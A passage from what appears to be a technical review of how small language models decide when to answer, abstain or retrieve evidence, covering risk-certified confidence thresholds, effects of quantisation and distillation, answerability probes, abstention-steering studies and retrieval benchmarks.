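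Usually the developer tries several thresholds and keeps the one that allows the most answers, which makes it more likely that a threshold passes by luck. The certificate compensates by dividing the 5% among the candidates. Shen's models used about 20 distinct confidence levels each, so each threshold gets 0.25%, and 0.9ⁿ does not fall below that until *n* = 57. When there are errors, the procedure uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which applies the same reasoning to the binomial distribution to find the highest true risk at which so few errors would still be plausible.

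With a risk limit of 20%, the procedure certified 3 of the 22 combinations:

| Model and benchmark | Coverage | Risk on test questions | Risk if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

Only one of these cases involves a model under 10 billion parameters. The confidence signal made very little difference in the two ARC-Challenge cases, since the models were accurate enough to answer almost everything. The threshold had much effect only on TruthfulQA, where it cut the risk by a third but removed more than half the answers.

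With a limit of 10%, nothing passed, partly because the sample was small. If a model answers all 200 calibration questions and there are 20 candidate thresholds, a 10% certificate allows at most 8 errors, or 4%. Qwen2.5-14B had a true error rate of around 8% on ARC-Challenge, which is within the limit, but proving it would have taken roughly 2,000 labelled questions. Luck probably also affected the results at 20%, where the certificate allows about 24 errors. Gemma 3 12B got no certificate, although it was slightly more accurate on ARC-Challenge than Qwen2.5-7B.

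A refusal to certify therefore means only that the developer can't yet show that the model is safe. The guarantee also holds only if future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, and the unsuccessful transfer to TruthfulQA shows how easily it can fail when they don't.

### How compression changes confidence

Most small models on personal devices have been compressed. One method, quantisation, stores each weight in fewer bits, commonly 4 to 8 instead of 16. Its effect on the model's confidence depends on how much the number of bits is reduced.

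Khan and colleagues found almost no change in accuracy or confidence at 8 or 6 bits. At 4 bits, the models lost accuracy and stayed just as confident:

| | Qwen3-0.6B, 16 bits | 4 bits | Qwen3-1.7B, 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.4% | 35.1% | 67.4% | 61.8% |
| Average letter probability | 67.6% | 68.3% | 91.4% | 90.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.182 | 0.332 | 0.240 | 0.284 |
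| AUROC, letter probability | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, agreement over four orders | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Agreement across orders held up better than letter probability, especially in the smaller model. Khan and colleagues simulated the simplest possible rounding. Better methods lose less at 4 bits, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to the results of a typical downloaded model.

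Milder compression of a larger model did little harm. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) ran Llama 3 8B on the same 3,000 trivia questions at about 5 bits and at 16. Across four subjects, the AUROC of its token probabilities was 0.62 to 0.71 at 5 bits and 0.64 to 0.68 at 16, and the subjects ranked in the same order at both. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) also found only small changes in average confidence, usually slight decreases at 4 bits. However, *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that averages can conceal changes in the gap between a model's confidence when it is right and when it is wrong.

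The threshold should be set on the compressed model. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds this way for three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and the risk stayed below the 10% limit at every precision. Compression mainly affected the share of questions the models were allowed to answer.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student can pick up the teacher's overconfidence. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher had an average confidence of 74.5% but an accuracy of 44.7%. A student trained on the teacher's output probabilities had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. Another student was trained on the outputs of a probe that read the teacher's hidden states. The probe was much better calibrated than the teacher's own outputs,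 and this student had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy.

A threshold tuned on the teacher should not be carried over to the student, even if the teacher is well calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a confidence estimate fitted to the teacher will be too high on tasks the teacher can handle but the student can't. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did not reproduce the way its teacher expressed confidence.

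## Abstaining from wrong answers and from questions with no answer

One SimpleQA question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. It has a right answer, but a small model has probably never stored it and should abstain because it would get the question wrong. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes a different kind of question, in which an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. The owner doesn't say what the dog weighs, so no model could work out the dose.

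A search or a larger model could settle the award question, but neither can supply the dog's weight. A system that escalates whenever its confidence is low would send the weight question to a larger model, when it should ask the owner. If a question rests on a false premise, the useful reply is to point out the mistake.

A single confidence threshold also works poorly for a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, because a model can give "25 mg" a high probability without knowing the dog's weight. Suppose most of a model's right answers have confidence above 0.6 and most of its wrong ones fall below that, while its answers to unanswerable questions are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.6 suits the answerable questions but lets through 43% of the answers to unanswerable ones. Raising it to 0.8 cuts that to 14% but also rejects many right answers.

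### Confidence and answerability

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. He gave each model 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware benchmark (120 of each for the 3-billion model). The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right, which allowed a comparison of three groups: right answers, wrong answers and unanswerable questions.

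Wagner tried to tell these groups apart using answer confidence and the model's hidden state. Answer confidence consisted of the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token. The hidden state is the list of numbers the model computes at the last token of the prompt, before it writes any of its answer. A hidden-state probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Wagner trained the same kind of simple classifier on both sources and tested it on held-out questions.

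| AUROC | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, right or wrong | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Confidence, answerable or not | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state, right or wrong | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state, answerable or not | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Answer confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in four of the five models, but detected unanswerable questions poorly in all five. The hidden-state probes detected unanswerable questions almost perfectly. They predicted errors worse than confidence did in the two smallest models, and better in the three larger ones.

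The second row understates how well confidence separates right answers from unanswerable questions. "Answerable" includes all the questions that the model got wrong, and its confidence on those was about as low as on the unanswerable ones. Suppose confidence is higher for a right answer than for an unanswerable question 80% of the time, and higher for a wrong answer 45% of the time. For a model with 28% accuracy, the AUROC for answerability is then 0.28 × 0.80 + 0.72 × 0.45 = 0.55, close to the 0.56 measured for Gemma. A confidence threshold therefore blocks some unanswerable questions, but Gemma's average confidence for right answers was only about 0.8 standard deviations above that for unanswerable questions, so the two groups overlap heavily.

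The probes might have grouped wrong answers with right ones only because both were labelled "answerable" in training. To check, Wagner retrained the probes without the questions that the model had got wrong. The probes still separated those questions from the unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

### How much the wording gives away

SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and differ in vocabulary. A classifier that only counted the words in each question, without running a language model, detected the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.87. Much of what the probes picked up may therefore have been the topic or style of the question.

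Asking the models whether they could answer correctly, and reading the probability of "yes", worked well for Gemma (AUROC 0.88) and Llama (0.81), but less well for the three Qwen models (0.59 to 0.66).

To avoid SelfAware's vocabulary, Wagner asked Gemma ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries. The probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 on this set, so it had learned something more general than one benchmark's wording. Answer confidence scored higher, at 0.90, because the model was less confident about names it had never seen. Made-up names are an easy case, so a test built from them will overstate how well any confidence signal works.

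Real users' mistakes are harder to catch. CREPE is a collection of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false premise. Sound and unsound questions come from the same people and sound alike, so counting words reached only 0.59. Wagner used 500 of each:

| Signal on CREPE | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
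| Asking whether the model can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained classifier | 0.69–0.73 |
| Hidden-state probe, difference of averages | 0.74–0.78 |

(The last row uses a simpler probe, which scores a question by how far its hidden state lies along the line between the average states of the two groups.)

The internal signal is still the best one available, but an AUROC of 0.7 limits its usefulness. Wagner set thresholds meant to keep the models from answering more than 15% of the false-premise questions. With those thresholds, the models answered only 9% to 27% of the sound questions in the final test, and few users would accept an assistant that turned away so many reasonable questions.

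### A policy with two thresholds

If confidence and answerability carry different information, a policy can use both. Wagner's policy answers only when the answerability score is above one threshold and the answer confidence is above another. It may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable questions that it would get wrong. Wagner certified both limits together at 90% confidence, using the same binomial bound as Shen's certificate.

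The table gives the share of the model's right answers that each policy let through in the final test. Coverage, by contrast, counts every answer given. "Failed" means the policy didn't pass certification.

| Policy | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 0.12 | failed | 0.27 | 0.31 | failed |
| Answerability only | failed | failed | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
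| Both, merged into one score | 0.88 | failed | failed | 0.81 | failed |
| Two thresholds | failed | failed | failed | 0.75 | 0.47 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the policy with two thresholds kept 75% of the right answers, while a single confidence threshold kept 31%. Neither policy answered any of the 41 unanswerable questions in the certification sample. To reject them all, the single threshold had to be so strict that it let through only 1 of 18 wrong answers, though the limits allowed many more. The two-threshold policy could use the probe to reject the unanswerable questions and set a looser confidence threshold, which let through 3 of the 18.

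The gap is large but the sample is tiny. There were 16 right answers in Llama's final test, so the comparison is 12 against 5. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the data, the two-threshold policy passed certification 68 times and kept 59% of the right answers on average, so the headline 75% came from a favourable split. The policy also failed on three of the five models. (The paper says that at 14 billion parameters no other policy passed, but its own results show that answerability alone did too.)

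No limit on wrong answers stricter than 50% passed on any model, partly because each certification sample contained only about 20 wrong answers. The models' low accuracy also matters, since a 2-billion-parameter model that gets 72% of answerable questions wrong has many wrong answers to withhold.

Merging the two signals into one score kept one more right answer on Llama, and on Gemma it was the best policy by a wide margin. A developer choosing only between answering and abstaining should probably try the merged score first. But separate thresholds show why the system abstained, which matters if it has to choose between escalating the question and asking the user about it.

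### Asking the model to check the premise

A prompt would be much simpler than a probe, but the one Wagner tried made two models object more often without making them much better at judging when to. Wagner tested Llama 3.1 8B on 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from CREPE. With an ordinary prompt, the model never challenged a premise. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound questions. For example, it wrongly claimed that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. With the same instruction, Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, which is slightly worse than chance.

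Wagner then used the probe to decide which questions got the special prompt, choosing the 35% that looked most suspect. With this selection, Llama challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. When a random 35% got the prompt instead, Llama challenged 26% of the false premises and 20% of the sound questions.

Wagner describes this as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges. But precision normally means the share of challenges made to questions that do have a false premise, and that rose from 56% to 75% on this sample, where half the questions have one. On the forum, where about a quarter do, the same rates would give 30% and 50%, so half of the challenges would still be to sound questions. Even when a question has a false premise, the challenge may be incorrect. An automatic check against CREPE's reference corrections confirmed 53% of Llama's explicit challenges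 to false premises, though it may have missed some that were right but worded differently.

### Whether models act on their uncertainty

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activations and seeing what happens to the answers.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested when models abstain, though none of their models was small. They turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with four options, always including the correct answer, so the only good reason to abstain was the risk of a wrong answer. Each model first had to answer 1,000 questions, then saw them again with a fifth option to abstain.

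GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in the second round. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of a question's difficulty, its subject or how easily a search could find relevant text. When its confidence was 77%, GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain.

GPT-4o's abstentions tracked its confidence but were not very selective. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. Assuming its answers would have been the same in both rounds, about 60% of the ones it withheld were right. Its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions, so abstaining below a simple threshold set outside the model would have worked far better. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it included a false warning that some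 questions might have no correct option, which gave the model a wrong reason to abstain.

For the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get a steering vector. Adding this vector while the model read a new question should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting it should lower that confidence.

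Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest steering towards low confidence, 28.2% without steering, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as the model answered more, which means about half of the additional answers were right. Steering therefore changed how often the model answered but hardly improved its choice of which questions to answer. Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62 on this task, so steering it could do little to improve that choice.

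Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The 67% is weaker evidence than it appears, because they measured the confidence shift as the movement of probability from option 5, "abstain", to the best of the other four options. The model picks the most probable option, so moving probability away from "abstain" is nearly the same as abstaining less. They had also built the steering vector from the gap between those same probabilities. The experiment shows that abstention depends on an internal quantity that researchers can raise or lower, but it is less convincing evidence that this quantity is confidence in the answer rather than reluctance to choose option 5.

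In a final experiment, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it abstained too often. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the prompt that worked for the other models, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and picked the one that produced the most abstention. A developer who relies on an instruction like this with a small model will probably need to test the wording too.

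### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied unanswerable questions instead, on ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some questions had no definitive answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary facts. A model scores every possible token before it writes the first one. They took the best score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the best score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure". The sign of this margin, positive for an answer and negative for an abstention, matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

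The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

Each layer of a language model adds to a running total, so the margin can be split into contributions from individual components. If the early layers contribute +6 and the late ones −2, the margin is +4 and the model answers. To find which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a dial running from off to on. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to switch every component off in one run and on in another. They labelled components "commitment-promoting" if they stayed on in the first run and "abstention-promoting" if they stayed off in the second. Together, these made up about 5% of a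 typical model.

The components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to answer builds up, and that the signal to abstain arrives too late and is too weak to reverse it.

The interventions support only part of that explanation. Removing the abstention-promoting components made the models answer more, as expected. But removing the commitment-promoting components also made them answer more, flipping 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. It also cut the average AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.03 for removing the abstention-promoting components. The commitment-promoting components apparently contribute much of the models' ability to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, so their name is misleading.

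Amplifying the components up to threefold gave tidier results:

| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify commitment-promoting components | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Amplify abstention-promoting components | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Each gain came with a loss of about the same size, much as in the steering experiment. In the first row, small models wrongly declined answerable questions slightly more often than they wrongly answered unanswerable ones, so their errors don't come only from being too eager to answer.

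Nguyen and colleagues got better decisions by training a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components, and letting it decide whether to answer, than by amplifying those components. Accuracy at telling answerable from unanswerable questions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and the share of answerable questions the models declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half the test questions were unanswerable, as the original rates imply, the share of unanswerable questions the models answered fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from declining fewer answerable questions.

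The same classifier trained on randomly chosen components was no better than the original margin, so the improvement depends on using the circuit. Without retraining, the circuit's classifier also beat the original margin on two new datasets, by 6.9 points on average. However, an existing method that uses a model's full activations reached about 79%, so a developer who only wants better decisions may not need to find the circuit.

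The two causal studies reach different conclusions about what goes wrong. Kumaran and colleagues describe a working control system in which the model forms a confidence and compares it with a threshold. After they accounted for Gemma's measured confidence, no further information about correctness in its activations predicted abstention. Nguyen and colleagues describe a control failure in which the model loses some of the useful information in its components when it adds them up. Both could be right, because one study used answerable questions and the other looked for unanswerable ones, and Wagner's results suggest that models represent the two differently. The difference in model size could also matter.

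Evidence for models of around 1 billion parameters is slight. In an informal experiment with Llama 3.2 1B and a Qwen2.5 model of similar size, questions about an invented planet raised the probability of words such as "unknown" and "fictional" in the middle layers, and later layers lowered it again. Replacing the activity of selected attention heads with their activity on a question about a real planet reduced that probability by about 14% in Llama and 7% in Qwen. These results fit the idea that later layers override an early signal of uncertainty, but the experiment used only a handful of prompts and measured word probabilities instead of decisions to abstain. It also relied on invented names, for which Wagner found that ordinary confidence already works.

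### Model size and reasoning

The benchmark from Kirichenko and colleagues covers many more kinds of unanswerable question. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain, in six overlapping categories:

- the answer is unknown to anyone
- the question has a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
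- the background information lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

For three of the datasets, they took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question.

Another language model judged whether each reply abstained, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. A reply counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing, even if it also gave a partial answer. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

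Size made almost no difference to average recall, which was nearly the same for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The best model overall was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. This is mildly encouraging for small models, although the smallest ones tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters and most of the models date from 2024. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models in the same family usually separated answerable from unanswerable questions better. The two results seem to conflict, but recall also depends on how readily a model abstains, so a larger model could separate the questions better and still answer just as many unanswerable ones.

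Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, to the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models' abstention recall was 24% lower on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science, where they were more accurate. Raising the 32-billion model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens further improved its accuracy, but its recall stayed flat or fell. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

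A likely cause is that this kind of training typically uses problems with a checkable answer and, like most benchmarks, gives no credit for abstaining. Results from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training, also suggest this. Recall generally rose during the earlier stages, which used example replies and human preferences, and fell in the last one, which rewarded checkable answers. The Tülu 3 model tested had 8 billion parameters, so the problem is not confined to large models.

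A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant increase in needless abstention. This is a much better result than Wagner's, where a prompt produced objections to most of the sound questions. The tasks probably explain the difference. Deleting half of a mathematics problem leaves an obvious gap, whereas a false premise in a real question may look plausible to the model. Before relying on such a prompt, a developer should test it on sound questions that resemble those with false premises.

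### Small models on AA-Omniscience

Few of these studies include the newest small models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) does, but it tests for gaps in knowledge, not for unanswerable questions. It contains 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining on everything scores 0. This score ranks models exactly as the scoring rule with *t* = 0.5 does.

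The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including partial answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. A model that answered 90 out of 100 questions correctly and got the other 10 wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%. If it got 10 right and 45 wrong and abstained on 45, the rate would be 50%, although most of its answers were wrong.

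Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gives results for models that fit on a laptop:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) | 12.7% | 84% | −61 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.8% | 80% | −57 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14.7% | 82% | −56 |

Out of every 100 questions, Qwen3.5 4B got about 13 right and 70 wrong, and failed to give a full answer to the remaining 17. In March 2026, it was the most capable model under 5 billion parameters on Artificial Analysis's general index. But if each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored 57 points higher on these questions.

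Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a much lower hallucination rate, 4%, on the current version of the test. The comparison with the Qwen models is only rough, because that version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and Gemini is a far larger system. But the change from Qwen3 4B to Qwen3.5 4B shows that a small model can give fewer wrong answers without learning more facts. Accuracy rose by a tenth of a point, while wrong answers fell by three or four per 100 questions.

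## Retrieving evidence and judging what comes back

Small models store few facts, so an obvious remedy is to let them look facts up. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. This involves deciding whether to search, whether the retrieved documents contain enough to answer the question, and whether to trust them.

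On the first decision, *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) restates an old rule for systems built on language models. A system should gather more evidence only if the expected improvement in its later decision exceeds the cost of gathering it. For a model that always answers, as in the earlier cost example, the improvement is the rise in its chance of being right multiplied by the penalty for an error.

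### When a search pays

Retrieved text can correct a model's wrong answer, but it can also mislead a model that would have answered correctly. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured both effects on PopQA, a set of 14,000 factual questions they built from a public database. They gave each model the single best-matching paragraph from Wikipedia.

GPT-3, which has about 175 billion parameters, named the wrong director for the film *The White Suit* when it answered from memory. It answered correctly after a search returned a paragraph about Lazar Ristovski that mentioned the film. GPT-3 also correctly answered from memory that Michael Shelley is a singer-songwriter, but it changed its answer to "mathematician" after the search returned a paragraph about a mathematician of the same name.

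| GPT-3 on PopQA | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Searching for every question raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, so the average benefit of a search was 0.07 times the penalty for an error. Searching only for the 17% of questions where it turned a wrong answer into a right one would have raised accuracy to 51%.

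The paragraph contained the right answer for only 42% of the questions. The published rates imply that accuracy on those questions rose from 51% to 84%, while on the rest it fell from 22% to 10%. If GPT-3 had correctly judged when the paragraph lacked the right answer and kept its original answer in those cases, its accuracy would have been about 48%, doubling the benefit of searching.

### Deciding whether to search

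Mallen and colleagues also proposed an early rule for skipping some searches. It looks up how many people view the Wikipedia page of the question's subject each month, and searches only if the number is below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each type of question, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, using three quarters of PopQA. With this rule, GPT-3 reached 46.5%, which was 5.3 points above the best fixed policy. (That version combined retrieved paragraphs with ones that GPT-3 wrote itself.)

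The rule was much less useful for models under 10 billion parameters. They answered so few questions correctly without searching that the rule triggered a search almost every time. Popularity was also a worse predictor of their accuracy. The correlation between the two was about 0.1 for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.4 for GPT-3.

Even a mediocre confidence signal could replace popularity in deciding when to search. Suppose GPT-3 uses the signal from the earlier example, which passes half of a model's right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones, and skips the search whenever its answer from memory passes. Out of 100 questions, it keeps 5 right answers that searching would have spoiled and loses 3.4 that searching would have corrected. Compared with searching every time, accuracy rises from 41% to 42.6% with 30% fewer searches. This assumes that the signal works equally well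 on the questions where searching changes the result.

Two 2026 studies compare adaptive policies with fixed ones, though neither tests that simple rule on a small model. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B short factual questions in Chinese, with no documents, with ten irrelevant ones, or with one useful document among nine irrelevant ones. They counted a refusal as justified if the model usually got the question wrong without documents. Their precision and refusal rates imply these shares:

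| Qwen2.5-7B | Right | Wrong | Justified refusal | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 40% | 57% | 3% | 0% |
| Ten irrelevant documents | 11% | 53% | 18% | 18% |
| One useful, nine irrelevant | 86% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

The value of always searching therefore depends heavily on how often the search engine finds a useful document.

Zhou and colleagues tried to limit the damage by sampling 16 answers and using the disagreement among them to measure uncertainty, both with and without the documents. Their policy sets one threshold for uncertainty without the documents and another for how much the documents change it. The model answers from memory if that seems sufficient, and may abstain only if neither memory nor the documents seem to help.

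Given ten irrelevant documents, the unmodified model answered correctly or justifiably refused 29% of the time. A single threshold for abstaining raised this to 44%, and the new policy raised it to 52%. Never retrieving gave 43%. But because the test included no relevant documents, the policy could not miss useful evidence by favouring memory. The policy also has to search before it can measure the change in uncertainty, so it saves no searches.

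The other study, *Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations* (Karpov, Anokhin and colleagues, 2026), tests controllers that decide when a model should stop searching. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token. After two rounds of tool use, it could either answer or search for up to four more rounds. The controllers based this choice on forecasts from the text of the model's reasoning, instead of a confidence score. The more elaborate controller also used labels for events, such as a failed attempt, and for longer stretches of activity, such as checking a result.

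The test covered 71 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | F1 | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer now | 0.434 | 561 |
| Always search further | 0.534 | 1,410 |
| Controller using text | 0.519 | 1,369 |
| Controller using text and labels | 0.519 | 1,372 |

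Always searching gave the best answers. The controllers saved about 3% of the output tokens but lowered F1 by 0.015. Answering immediately a random 5% of the time would save as many output tokens with an expected F1 of 0.529, so by this measure the controllers were worse than chance. However, they also took input tokens into account and may have saved more of those.

In a separate test on 65 HotpotQA questions, a controller with the same kinds of labels made 110 tool calls and scored an F1 of 0.565. When the model could always retrieve, it made 134 calls and scored 0.542. This result is more promising, but the sample is too small to show that skipping searches improved the answers.

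### Whether small models can use a good passage

These policies assume that a model can use a relevant document when it gets one. Pandey (2026) argues in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* that models of up to 7 billion parameters mostly can't. The main experiment tested SmolLM2-360M and three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all compressed to 4 bits. The questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

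Pandey first ran each model without documents and called a question "known" if the model got it right. The model then answered again, either with ordinary search results or with a passage that contained the answer:

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions still right, search results | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known questions still right, answer in passage | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |
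| Unknown questions now right, search results | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown questions now right, answer in passage | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |

Even when given passages containing the answer, the models got wrong 42% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. The 100% figure is for the 360-million-parameter model, which had answered only 11 questions correctly from memory. The 7-billion-parameter model had answered 18.5% correctly. With ordinary search, it lost 9.5 of those 18.5 points and gained 6.5 on questions it had missed, for a net loss of 3 points. With passages containing the answer, it had a net gain of 4.2 points.

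The scoring exaggerates the failure. Pandey counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly, ignoring articles, punctuation and capital letters. When asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, the 3-billion-parameter model replied that, according to the context, construction took place between 1887 and 1889. This was marked wrong because the reference answer was "1889". Giving a model a retrieved passage encourages this kind of reply, so the scoring can penalise a model for explaining its answer. Pandey estimates that accepting wordy and partial matches would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%.

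The "known" questions also create a bias. Pandey selected them because the model had matched the reference exactly on one run, sometimes through a lucky guess or choice of words. Any change to the prompt, even adding harmless text, would lose some of those matches. The net figures avoid this bias because they cover all the questions, but they still depend on exact matching.

Pandey checked only whether the answer appeared somewhere in the passage, but a passage can contain the answer without supporting it. For example, it can mention Denmark without saying that Jutland is there. Even a relevant passage may not be enough, because HotpotQA questions often need facts from two. Dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed accuracy by at most one point, but this doesn't show that the remaining passages answered the question.

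The standard prompt included an instruction to answer based on the provided context, which might have discouraged the model from using its memory. Pandey tested this on the 3-billion-parameter model with 200 questions. Accuracy was 12.5% when the model was told to use the context only if it helped, compared with 12.0% with the standard prompt and 19.5% without documents. The instruction to rely on the context is therefore not the main cause of the drop in accuracy, at least for that model. None of the three wordings included an instruction to keep the answer short.

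Pandey attributes most failures to models ignoring the context, because 61% to 100% of the wrong answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage. But those figures include questions that the models had never got right. Ignoring the passage also doesn't easily explain why models lost answers they had previously got right, since a model that ignored it should have repeated its earlier answer. Something about the longer prompt evidently changed the reply, even if the model didn't use the facts in it.

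Other experiments give much better results for models of the same size. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, also ran Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits and scored it by exact match on the same two question sets. Given passages that the datasets mark as supporting the answer, Qwen2.5-7B and two other small models got 53% to 73% right on the questions suitable for the study's main test. Those questions were easier than average, and the reply format probably helped too, because it had separate fields for the answer and the reasoning.

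In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to judge answers by meaning, and found that retrieval raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 32% to 46.6% on HotpotQA and from 6.6% to 28.8% on MuSiQue. Mallen and colleagues accepted any reply containing the right answer, and found that a 2.7-billion-parameter model with retrieval beat GPT-3 without it.

These results count against a general rule that models under 7 billion parameters can't use what they retrieve. But they support Pandey's narrower warning that adding documents can make a small model worse, as ten irrelevant ones did in Zhou and colleagues' test. Even on Pandey's figures, the 7-billion-parameter model would benefit from searching only when it failed the earlier confidence check. It would gain 5.2 points and lose 4.7, a net gain of 0.5, instead of losing 3 overall.

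### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

A model that reads its documents well can still be misled by them. Setiawan built a benchmark called GRAB-RAG to compare this problem with a simple lack of evidence. It tests the same questions with four sets of five passages:

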